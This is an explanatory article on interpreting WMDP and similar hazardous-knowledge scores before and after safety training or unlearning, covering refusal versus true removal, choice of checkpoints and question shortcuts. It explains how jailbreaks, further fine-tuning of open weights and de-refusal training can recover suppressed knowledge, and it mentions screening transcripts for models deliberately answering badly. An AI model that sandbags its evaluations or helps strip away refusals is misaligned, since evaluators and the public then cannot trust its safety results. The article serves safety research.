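# Comparing hazardous-knowledge test scores before and after safety training

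## What is compared and what the dispute is about

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of exam questions on subjects such as virology, toxic chemicals and computer intrusion. Researchers give the questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The questions are a proxy for dangerous expertise and omit its most dangerous parts. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A natural way to check that training is to give the model the same test before and after it.

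Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before safety training and 560 (56%) afterwards. It may have lost some of its knowledge. It may have refused 200 questions and answered the other 800 as well as before, since 70% of 800 is 560. Or it may have answered 200 questions in a format the marking program couldn't read, such as a paragraph of discussion instead of a single letter, which would lower the score by the same amount as 200 refusals. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened.

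The question format can even determine whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of 3,668 questions, on models that include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models refused a substantial share of the questions in open-ended form but almost none in multiple-choice form. In multiple choice, they picked the right letter about as often on questions they had mostly refused when open-ended as on questions they had never refused. Someone who graded only the open-ended replies could have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge. The experiment shows that refusal can hide intact knowledge, but because it compares formats rather than stages of training, it does not show how much of any particular before-and-after drop comes from refusal.

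### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages and save copies of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, along the way. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computation. It adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. During this stage, the model learns most of the facts it can state. It also learns most of its hazardous knowledge, because the text includes virology papers and hacking manuals. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is the base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse.

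Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good replies, until it answers questions and holds a conversation. Safety training similarly pairs harmful requests with refusals or deflections. Developers usually mix the two kinds of training, so the resulting checkpoint, the instruct model, differs from the base model in how it answers questions as well as in what it refuses.

Safety training of this kind acts on a model's replies. The model can learn to refuse a class of questions while the relevant facts remain in its weights, and the training procedure does not check for this. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and it can succeed because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer.

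Unlearning is an attempt to go further. It is additional training on a finished model, with the aim that the model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced one such method along with the test itself, under the name Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands on a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU adjusts the weights to minimise a sum of two terms:

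L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term is small when the model's activations on hazardous text lie close to a fixed random direction, scaled up so far that later layers have trouble processing them. The retain term is small when the activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, stay close to those of the original model. α sets the balance between the two terms. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the score on a general-knowledge exam by one point. Most of the dispute is about whether the model lost the hazardous knowledge when its biology score fell.

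A developer can also use data filtering, which removes hazardous documents from the text before pretraining so that the model never learns their content. A filtered model's scores are useful for comparison because they show how a model performs when it actually lacks the knowledge.

### The WMDP benchmark

Many of the published comparisons use WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together over twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners to write it, according to the Center's announcement of the first release, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li and colleagues put the cost above $200,000. They objected that existing tests of dangerous capabilities were private and that each covered only a few specific scenarios, such as whether a model could build a biological weapon from start to finish. Outside researchers could not use those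 tests, and a model that failed in the scenarios tested might still be useful to an attacker in others.

Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and wrote questions for those steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

| Part | Questions | Share of the whole | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
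| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | Past bioweapons programmes, virology, genetic engineering, access to materials |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | General knowledge, sourcing, synthesis, purification, deployment |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | Reconnaissance, finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, keeping control afterwards |

More than half of the WMDP questions concern cybersecurity, so a 20-point fall in the biology score alone would lower the combined score by only about 7 points. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center's announcement, and the version that Li and colleagues later described has 3,668, so scores from the two versions are based on different sets of questions.

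Every question offers four choices. An invented one on a harmless subject has the same form:

> How many days does a worker honeybee take to develop from egg to adult?
> A. 16
> B. 21
> C. 24
> D. 30

The answer is B. Queens take about 16 days and drones about 24, so a vague memory of beekeeping is not enough to answer the question. A model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, so 25% is the lowest score to expect from a model that answers every question. On the 408 chemistry questions, chance would usually put a guessing model between 21% and 29%. A score well below 25% is a warning sign, because lack of knowledge does not produce it but refusals or unreadable answers marked as wrong easily can. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with likelihood scoring, which counts whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

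A public exam on weapons could itself help an attacker, so the authors wrote questions on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies next to it or forms one component of it. They dropped every question that domain experts flagged as too sensitive. Two further experts reviewed each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. Lawyers then helped assess the question set against United States export controls.

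After the cuts, scores on the remaining questions may no longer track the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 sensitive biology questions that they kept private. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but the evidence comes from one small model, and with only 122 private questions, a gap of several points could be chance. There are also separate doubts about what the individual questions measure.

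The benchmark is meant to measure hazardous knowledge in a model and to give researchers a target on which to test unlearning. These purposes can conflict. As a measurement, the score should reflect what is in the weights, whether or not the model reveals it in its answers. But researchers testing unlearning try to lower that score, and a method that only makes the knowledge harder to reach will lower it too. The *WMDP* entry in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations hosted by the UK government, repeats both purposes and lists the test under "Safeguards".

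Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to assemble its knowledge into the steps of an attack. They were more confident about low scores, writing that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That inference is reasonable for a base model if the questions are sound and the model can handle their format. It is much weaker after safety training or unlearning, because both can lower the score without removing the knowledge.

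### Withheld and removed knowledge

Once format problems are ruled out, a lower score after safety training can be interpreted in two ways. The model may still have the knowledge but not show it in its answers, in which case the knowledge can be recovered without new information, for instance by rewording the questions or training the model briefly on unrelated facts. Or the safety training may have removed the knowledge, in which case the model would need about as much training to relearn it as it needed to learn it the first time.

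Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine that history had gone the other way and the model had trained on text with the other year. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The removal is complete when

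I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that had lost the founding date could still rule out the Middle Ages.

Nobody can read this quantity off a real model, so researchers look for signs of recovery instead. The obvious experiment is to train the model on the lost material again and time it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) sets up the comparison with three checkpoints: the original model θ₀, the model after unlearning θᵤ and the model after a limited amount of relearning θᵣ. With E as the score on a given test, the two quantities of interest are

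Δᵤ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵤ) and Δᵣ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ)

If a model scores 64 at first, 31 after unlearning and 62 after brief relearning, then it is 33 points below its first score after unlearning (Δᵤ) and 2 points below it after relearning (Δᵣ). This recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

Deeb and Roger see two weaknesses in experiments of this kind. If the relearning material contains the facts on the test, the model may be learning them afresh. And a count of training steps means little without knowing how many steps a model with no trace of the knowledge would need. Some methods are also designed to slow later training, which would look like removal if judged by training speed. Deeb and Roger therefore divided the unlearned facts into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, then retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Any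 facts that return in the second group must already have been in the weights. For facts from pretraining, they recovered most of the lost accuracy this way.

A model can fall between the definitions of "withheld" and "removed". It might need a tenth of the original training to regain a subject, or it might keep some facts and lose others, and a single average over 1,273 biology questions would not distinguish these two cases. The two terms are best treated as the ends of a scale, with a model's position determined by how hard it is to recover the knowledge.

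There is little disagreement that refusal training suppresses hazardous knowledge without removing it. The Center for AI Safety itself describes ordinary safeguards this way, and offers unlearning as the method that removes the knowledge altogether. The dispute is about whether unlearning does so. Li and colleagues reported as evidence that linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read an answer from a model's activations, did little better than chance after RMU. They also acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Deeb and Roger reply that a probe of the activations can miss information that is still in the weights, and point out that jailbreaks work on RMU models where the probes fail.

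*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) supports the objection with a mathematical argument. It separates the decoder, which turns a model's internal states into words, from the backbone, which produces those states. Changes to the decoder can reduce the information visible in the output to nearly zero, while the amount left in the internal states depends only on the backbone. A low score would then be evidence about the decoder. The argument shows that information can be suppressed without being erased and gives a reason to expect this, but how far it applies to a particular method depends on which part of the model that method changes.

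### Why open weights raise the stakes

Some developers keep their model's weights private and let users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The difference between withheld and removed knowledge matters in both settings, but a company that hosts its own model has other defences. It can filter requests and replies, watch for jailbreaks, close accounts and replace the model when it finds a weakness. It can also apply unlearning as the last step before release, after which ordinary users have no access to the weights. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further, which makes it more like an open-weight model, but the company still runs that training and can inspect it.

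Users of an open-weight model can bypass all of these defences. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can continue the training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If safety training only withheld the knowledge, a modest amount of further training may bring it back, and the low score from before release would not apply to the retrained model. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their method, RMU, which they designed for models behind an interface. When they applied it to Mistral-7B, an open base model, and then trained the result on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity score recovered.

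That text was the same material the method had targeted, so the recovery alone does not show that the knowledge had been there all along. The person holding the weights gets the knowledge either way. Even real removal protects an open-weight model only to the extent that finding the missing material and teaching it again takes effort. That effort is small for a few public documents, but it could be considerable for a broad body of expert knowledge scattered over thousands of papers. An attacker would avoid most of it if the knowledge had only been withheld.

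## Choosing which two checkpoints to compare

An ideal test of safety training would compare a model just before and just after that training, with nothing else changed. Outside researchers can rarely get such a pair. Developers of open-weight models often publish a base model and an instruct model, but they do a great deal of other training between the two. Companies that host their own models typically keep the versions without safeguards private (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*). Researchers therefore use the pairs they can get, and the meaning of a score difference depends on the pair.

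| Pair | What changes between the two | What a score difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and instruct model | Extra training data, practice with question formats, the chat template and safety training | The combined effect of all training after pretraining |
| Instruct model and a helpful-only version that never had refusal training | Refusal training, plus any other difference between the two training runs | The effect of refusal training, if the developer kept everything else the same |
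| Instruct model and a helpful-only version made by undoing its refusals | Refusals, plus anything the further training taught or damaged | Roughly how much of the score the refusals were hiding |
| Pre-mitigation model and post-mitigation model | Whatever the developer counts as a mitigation: trained refusals, filters around the model, or both | How far the safeguards together reduce what a user can get |
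| One checkpoint with its filters off and then on | The filters only | The effect of the filters, and nothing about the weights |

A base model and its instruct version are the easiest pair to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because the instruct version has had other training besides safety training. Suppose the base model scores 60% on the biology questions and the instruct version scores 63%. Safety training may have had no effect on the score, or it may have lowered it by five points while the rest of the training raised it by eight.

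### What else separates a base model from its instruct version

An instruct model has seen more data than its base model, and some of that data may be technical. According to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI pretrained Grok 4.6 on data up to January 2026, then gave it supplemental training with data from as late as June. The supplemental data included text written by other models, which xAI selected for reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one would therefore measure new knowledge along with the effects of safety training.

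The instruct model has also been trained to answer questions. A base model given an exam question may continue with another question, because exams in its training text list questions one after another. Likelihood scoring removes part of this disadvantage, but the base model must still infer from the prompt that a letter should come next. Researchers often make this easier by putting a few solved questions before the real one.

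The chat template, a set of markers that the developer places around each message to show who is speaking, can also distort the comparison. An instruct model's later training uses these markers throughout, but a base model may never have been trained on them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers put the chat template of Google's Gemma 2 9B around requests to the base version of the same model, which mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, handled its own template without trouble. Using the template can therefore lower some base models' scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge, while omitting it makes the instruct model answer in a format it was not trained to use.

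The instruct model does not always score higher, although these differences would seem to favour it and many researchers assume that it will. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested that assumption on 16 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruct version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model when the prompt contained no solved examples. With eight examples, the gap shrank to about four points. On MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs for which they listed results. Instruction tuning did help some small models, raising Llama3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2% on a harder mathematics test.

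The results also depended on the grading program. On that harder test, the instruct version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one program and 0.8 points below with another. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the two programs ranked the base and instruct versions in opposite order.

School arithmetic contains very little that a model would refuse, so refusal training probably didn't cause these gaps. They show that an instruct model can score well below its base model for other reasons, so a similar drop on a hazardous-knowledge test is weak evidence about safety training. The size of the gaps is less informative. Munjal and colleagues deliberately varied the opening of the answer for base models but used ordinary random sampling for instruct models, and they left a comparison with identical procedures to later work. They also gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and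 counted it as solved if any attempt was right. This scoring rule would be useless on WMDP, where 20 random guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

### Base models also refuse

A base model sometimes refuses harmful requests even before refusal training, so it can't be treated as a control that never refuses. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should decline, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat version of each. They took each model's most probable reply and counted it as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as an apology or "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

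In the Qwen and Gemma models, refusals before and after chat training seemed to have the same internal cause. The researchers found a pattern of activations that accompanied refusal in the chat version, and when they suppressed it in the base model, the refusals almost disappeared. Chat training apparently strengthened a tendency to refuse that the base model already had.

One objection is that these models may have learned to refuse from chatbots. ChatGPT's replies have circulated on the web since late 2022, so a model trained on recent web text also learns to predict chatbot refusals. Some developers also mix instruction data into pretraining. Alibaba reports doing this for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. A checkpoint labeled "base" may therefore already have had some instruction tuning or safety work.

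Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT came out, yet the model still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and many were statements that it did not understand or could not help. Suppressing the internal pattern did not stop them. A weak model that continues a conversation with "I don't know how to" may just be predicting what people write online. These results suggest that refusals can appear without chatbot text in the training data, though perhaps not the fluent kind that newer base models produce.

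The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on refusal rates. Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer layout and all of them when the prompt first described a chat with a helpful and polite assistant. The 48% average therefore holds only for the prompts in that experiment. It was also measured on openly harmful requests, which models refuse far more readily than multiple-choice exam questions.

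A base model's tendency to refuse has little effect on a before-and-after comparison that uses likelihood scoring, because that method ignores refusals. With written answers, refusals may already have lowered the base score, which would make the effect of safety training look smaller than it was. Researchers who grade written answers therefore need to count refusals at both checkpoints.

### When no pre-mitigation model exists

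A developer could avoid most of these problems by comparing two instruct models, one with safety training and one without. Bowen and colleagues define the pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the post-mitigation model on uncontroversial subjects. If the developer teaches helpfulness and refusal together, no earlier checkpoint meets this definition.

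If every batch in a training run mixes coding problems, ordinary questions and harmful requests, and the model is rewarded for solving the problems and declining the harmful requests, it learns both behaviors together. After a tenth of the run it is a poor assistant that sometimes refuses, and by the end it is a good assistant that refuses reliably, so no checkpoint contains a good assistant that never refuses. OpenAI moved some of its safety training in this direction for its current flagship model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built new protections for users under 18 into post-training, the general stage of training that follows pretraining.

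A developer in this position has to make a helpful-only model for the evaluation. It can repeat the later training without the refusal examples, which is expensive and produces a model that may differ from the original in other ways. Or it can train the finished model further until it stops refusing, which is cheaper but may damage some abilities or teach new ones. Bowen and colleagues used the second method on Llama-3 models, which kept their accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions while refusing much less.

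A helpful-only model does not always get the higher score. OpenAI gave three new biological prediction tests to both Astra and a helpful-only version of it. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the third, where it scored 0.35 against Astra's 0.40 (1 is perfect). Refusals by Astra cannot explain the third result, since they would have lowered Astra's score. Random variation or some other difference between the two models could explain it. If the helpful-only version had instead scored higher by the same amount, that would be equally poor evidence that refusals had hidden Astra's knowledge.

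The label "helpful-only" also needs checking, because a model may still refuse requests after its developer has removed the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that in Meta's cybersecurity evaluations, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" persistently refused requests. Anthropic described the versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it tested on weapons-related subjects as "low-refusal" but didn't say how often they refused. A developer can easily address this by publishing the helpful-only model's refusal rate on the test next to its score.

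### Should developers report both scores?

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report dangerous-capability scores from both before and after mitigation, because the two measure different things. The pre-mitigation score estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, training it further or stealing its weights. It is the relevant score for deciding whether to release the weights and how heavily to guard them. The post-mitigation score estimates what someone can get through the ordinary product, and so whether the safeguards work. Both scores are lower bounds, because a more skilful tester might get more out of either model.

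To show how the two work together, they tested four models from 2024 on WMDP's chemistry questions. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used multiple-choice accuracy as a stand-in because the models rarely refused in that format. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar accuracy, between 70% and 75%, and would have looked equally dangerous on that measure alone. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. With only 39 requests, 10–15% is about four to six replies, so the test can distinguish o1 from GPT-4o but not from the other two models, which complied about as rarely.

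Bowen and colleagues also discuss an objection to their proposal. Developers run these evaluations to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting, and one sound argument is enough. A developer could show either that the model cannot do anything dangerous even without safeguards, or that it reliably refuses and the refusals hold up under attack, and could stop testing as soon as either argument succeeded. Another drawback of making a helpful-only model is that the company then has to protect a copy of its model that will help anyone with anything.

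They answer that the results should guide later decisions as well as justify the current release. If a model is harmless but its refusals are weak, the developer knows to improve its safeguards before training a more capable one. Testing a dangerous model with strong refusals shows the developer how much would be at stake if the safeguards failed. They recommend strict access controls to limit the security risk.

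The single-argument reply is reasonable for one release decision if that argument is sound, but this condition has become harder to meet. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how developers' claims about misuse have come to depend on safeguards. According to the essay, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were strong, though not a full safety case, and Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. When a release depends on safeguards that may fail, the pre-mitigation score shows how bad a failure could be. The reply also does not help anyone who wants to know how safety training changed a score, because a single score cannot show a change.

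### Checkpoints in the 2026 system cards

Early in 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely tested models both before and after safety mitigations. OpenAI's o1 report was their best example of a detailed comparison. Google had listed only post-mitigation evaluations for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had concentrated on pre-mitigation ones. Outside evaluators mostly tested the post-mitigation models they could access through an interface. The 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models, show that some of this has changed.

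Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, lists three kinds of checkpoint tested for catastrophic risks: several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's description of a further check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted answers. This is useful because a model can lower its score without openly refusing.

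Anthropic continues to report on helpful-only versions in its later cards. In July, it tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 and the fully trained model on running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one on its own, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. These are the two kinds of results Bowen and colleagues asked for, but they concern influence campaigns rather than weapons knowledge. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports on a helpful-only version in the influence-campaign test.

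OpenAI used different checkpoints for different questions about Astra. To judge whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, it tested the version with refusal training and reported each score both as measured and with refusals counted as successes. To judge whether the model could help an expert create a new threat, it also tested a helpful-only version, because it had trained the ordinary one to refuse in many of those areas. For one of these tests, OpenAI put the higher of the two versions' results in its table. That is sensible for a cautious estimate of danger, but anyone using such a figure as a "before" or "after" score has to check which version produced it.

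OpenAI also gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards to test. SecureBio ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production filters switched off, but its scores on virology questions came from the pre-release checkpoint, which could still refuse. SecureBio excluded the refused questions from those scores. It used the helpful-only checkpoint for other tasks.

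Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels by the severe risk a model could pose "without additional mitigations", so the relevant measure is the model's ability before mitigation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for the approach to content-safety evaluation. Anyone using a Gemini score in a comparison has to check more than one document to establish which version Google tested.

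xAI has become more exact about the checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described all its evaluations as coming from a "near-final release checkpoint", which left room for changes before release. For Grok 4.6, xAI states that its results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise. It ran most of its biology and chemistry tests, including WMDP, without production safeguards, in order to measure what the model can do "when unrestricted".

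xAI describes its safeguards as layers: training that teaches the model to refuse, instructions in the system prompt, and filters on some products. Switching off the prompt and the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, because they are in the weights of the deployed checkpoint. The WMDP scores for Grok 4.6 are therefore "after" scores in any comparison of safety training, and the "before" scores would have to come from a helpful-only version of the same model.

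## Checking what the test questions measure

A model's score can stay high after safety training has removed its hazardous knowledge, either because the model can pick the right letter without knowing the subject or because some of the questions are harmless. WMDP has both problems, and researchers have estimated the size of each.

### How a model can answer without the knowledge

Another invented question about bees shows the first problem:

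> Why do honeybees perform a waggle dance?
> A. To keep warm
> B. To show other workers the direction and distance of a food source
> C. To attract a queen
> D. To clean their wings

Someone who knows nothing about bees would probably still choose the right answer, B, because it is the longest option and the only one with any detail. People who write exam questions often qualify the right answer until it is strictly true and spend less effort on the wrong ones. A language model's training text includes many exams, so the model can learn this pattern.

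The wording of a question can also give its answer away. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) found this problem in TOFU, a test in which researchers teach a model facts about fictional authors and then try to make it forget some of them. One question is about how a novelist uses her Chilean background. One of the six options is that she draws on Chile's history and culture, while the others involve subjects such as Japanese gardens and ancient Egypt. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 60% on the test before anyone had taught it about the authors, and because they are fictional, none of that score came from knowledge of them.

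WMDP covers real subjects, which makes guessing harder to separate from knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. They then deleted the questions and showed three models only the four options. Llama 3.3 70B still chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, where random guessing gives 25%. Llama 3.3, which scored highest, probably hadn't memorised the test from the web, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

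Some of this accuracy may still come from knowledge of biology. If three options are false statements about a virus and the fourth is true, a model that knows virology can pick the true one without seeing the question. The experiment therefore identifies questions that a model can answer without reading them, but only some of these require no knowledge of biology.

### The shortcut, robust and cloze subsets

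O'Brien and colleagues used the options-only results to divide the 1,273 biology questions into two groups. They labeled the 405 questions (32%) that all three models answered correctly "shortcut" questions, and the other 868 the "robust" subset. Random, independent guessing would make all three models correct on only about 20 questions. The robust subset still includes questions that one or two models got right from the options alone, so it reduces guesswork compared with the full set but doesn't eliminate it.

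They also made a verified cloze subset, in which the model never sees the options. The scoring program gives it the question and calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. A long answer would be at a disadvantage, because every extra word lowers its total probability, so the program divides by length:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · log p(a | question)

Here a is one of the answers and |a| is its length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options or rule any out. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. Dropping 197 of these left 1,076. The remaining questions come from all of WMDP-Bio, so they can include shortcut questions.

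O'Brien and colleagues tested several open-weight models on each set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the usual pattern:

| Question set | Questions | What the model sees | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | Question and four options | 72.43% |
| Shortcut questions | 405 | Question and four options | 89.14% |
| Robust subset | 868 | Question and four options | 64.63% |
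| Verified cloze subset | 1,076 | Question only | 46.28% |

The shortcut questions raise the full score about eight points above the robust one, so the full score probably overstates this model's knowledge. The 26-point gap between the full set and the cloze subset is harder to interpret, because the method of answering changes along with the questions. A model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the exam's phrasing of it, so the cloze score may well understate this model's knowledge.

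These figures change what total ignorance should look like. Suppose the model lost all the relevant biology but kept its 89.14% on the shortcut questions and guessed at the rest. Its score on the full set would be

(0.8914 × 405 + 0.25 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 0.45

This is a high estimate, since some of the 89% must depend on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models from scratch on text without the hazardous biology, and these scored about 40% on the full set. These models got 49% to 57% of the shortcut questions right, against 73% for an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered text, so those questions measure some knowledge. A model without the hazardous knowledge may therefore score closer to 40% than to 25%. Zephyr-7B's 31% after RMU is lower than the longest-option rule would achieve, which suggests that RMU interfered with the model's handling of biology questions in general,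 as well as any effect it had on the model's knowledge.

The choice of subset can change the direction of a result. The instruct version of OLMo-2 7B scores about one point below its base model on the full set but more than two points above it on the cloze subset.

### Harmless questions in the cybersecurity part

WMDP-Cyber has a different fault. Easley and Farquhar sampled 128 of its questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One is about the command that changes a file's permissions, and another is about which program compresses files. A model that had unlearned only dangerous knowledge could still answer such questions, so the model's score should not fall to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

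They worked out where it should fall for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. If the model guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its 58% accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, its score is

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The 58% is probably too low for the harmless questions, which tend to be basic. Gemma correctly answered all three of Easley and Farquhar's examples. If it got all 20 right, the score would be (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. A model that had lost all of the dangerous knowledge and nothing else would then score between 30% and 37%. A lower score would suggest that it had lost harmless knowledge too, or that something had disrupted its answers.

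In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used an unlearning method called CUT, which lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. CUT also greatly lowered the model's score on the introductory computer-security questions in a general-knowledge exam, and they concluded that it had removed too much knowledge.

The floor of 30% is approximate. Twenty out of 128 is 16%, but with a sample this small the true share could be from about 10% to 23%, or roughly 200 to 450 of the 1,987 questions. People also disagree about which knowledge is dangerous, since an intruder needs to know about file permissions as much as an administrator does. Easley and Farquhar used the range to assess their own unlearning method, which scored 37%, at the top of the range. The first release of WMDP gives some independent support for their estimate, because Li and colleagues had filed 295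 of its 2,225 cybersecurity questions (13%) under "background knowledge". Shortcuts would raise the floor further, because the calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge does no better than chance on the other 108 questions.

### The withheld biology questions

The main evidence in WMDP's favour comes from 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld because they were sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The first version of the paper reports the same for Yi-34B, a model about five times as large. Unlearning with CUT lowered the score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi. If the public questions had been a poor substitute for the sensitive ones, scores on the withheld questions could have stayed high while the public scores fell.

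Results from two models support only a limited conclusion. Testing each model before and after unlearning gives four pairs of scores on the public and sensitive questions, two pairs high and two near 30%. Any method that damaged a model's general knowledge of biology would produce the same pattern. Researchers would need many models with scores spread across the range, and more than 122 questions, to find out whether a five-point fall on the public questions goes with a five-point fall on the sensitive ones.

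The withheld questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they probably share some of the shortcuts, and CUT's training text included papers that the question writers had used. The result therefore supports the claim that removing the most sensitive questions did not spoil WMDP-Bio as a measure of this kind of knowledge. It does not show whether either set measures the ability to make a weapon, and the experiment did not cover chemistry or cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats lower WMDP scores after unlearning as proxy evidence that does not establish complete or robust removal.

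### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological-risk tests used by eight AI companies. On most of the public multiple-choice tests, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by June 2025. Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated and thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. Like Li and colleagues, they trusted low scores more than high ones.

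The highest recent scores are close together, though well short of 100%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Chem scores from 58.6% to 78.2%, obtained by likelihood scoring. The top three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are within 1.2 points of each other, or about five questions out of 408. GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, had already scored between 70% and 75% in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The gain since then is small, but the newer models' scores may understate their knowledge, because likelihood scoring doesn't let a model reason before answering.

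Saturation matters less for a before-and-after comparison than for a ranking of new models, because it hides gains and the usual concern after safety training is a loss. But an easy test can also miss a loss. If a model lost only specialist knowledge and kept what is in textbooks, its WMDP score might barely change.

### Harder tests and the refusals they invite

The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure that specialist knowledge. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025, with questions from dozens of expert virologists. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, often with an image, and the model has to identify the problem. The writers tried to avoid questions whose answers are on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models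 at the time, scored 43.8% on the test.

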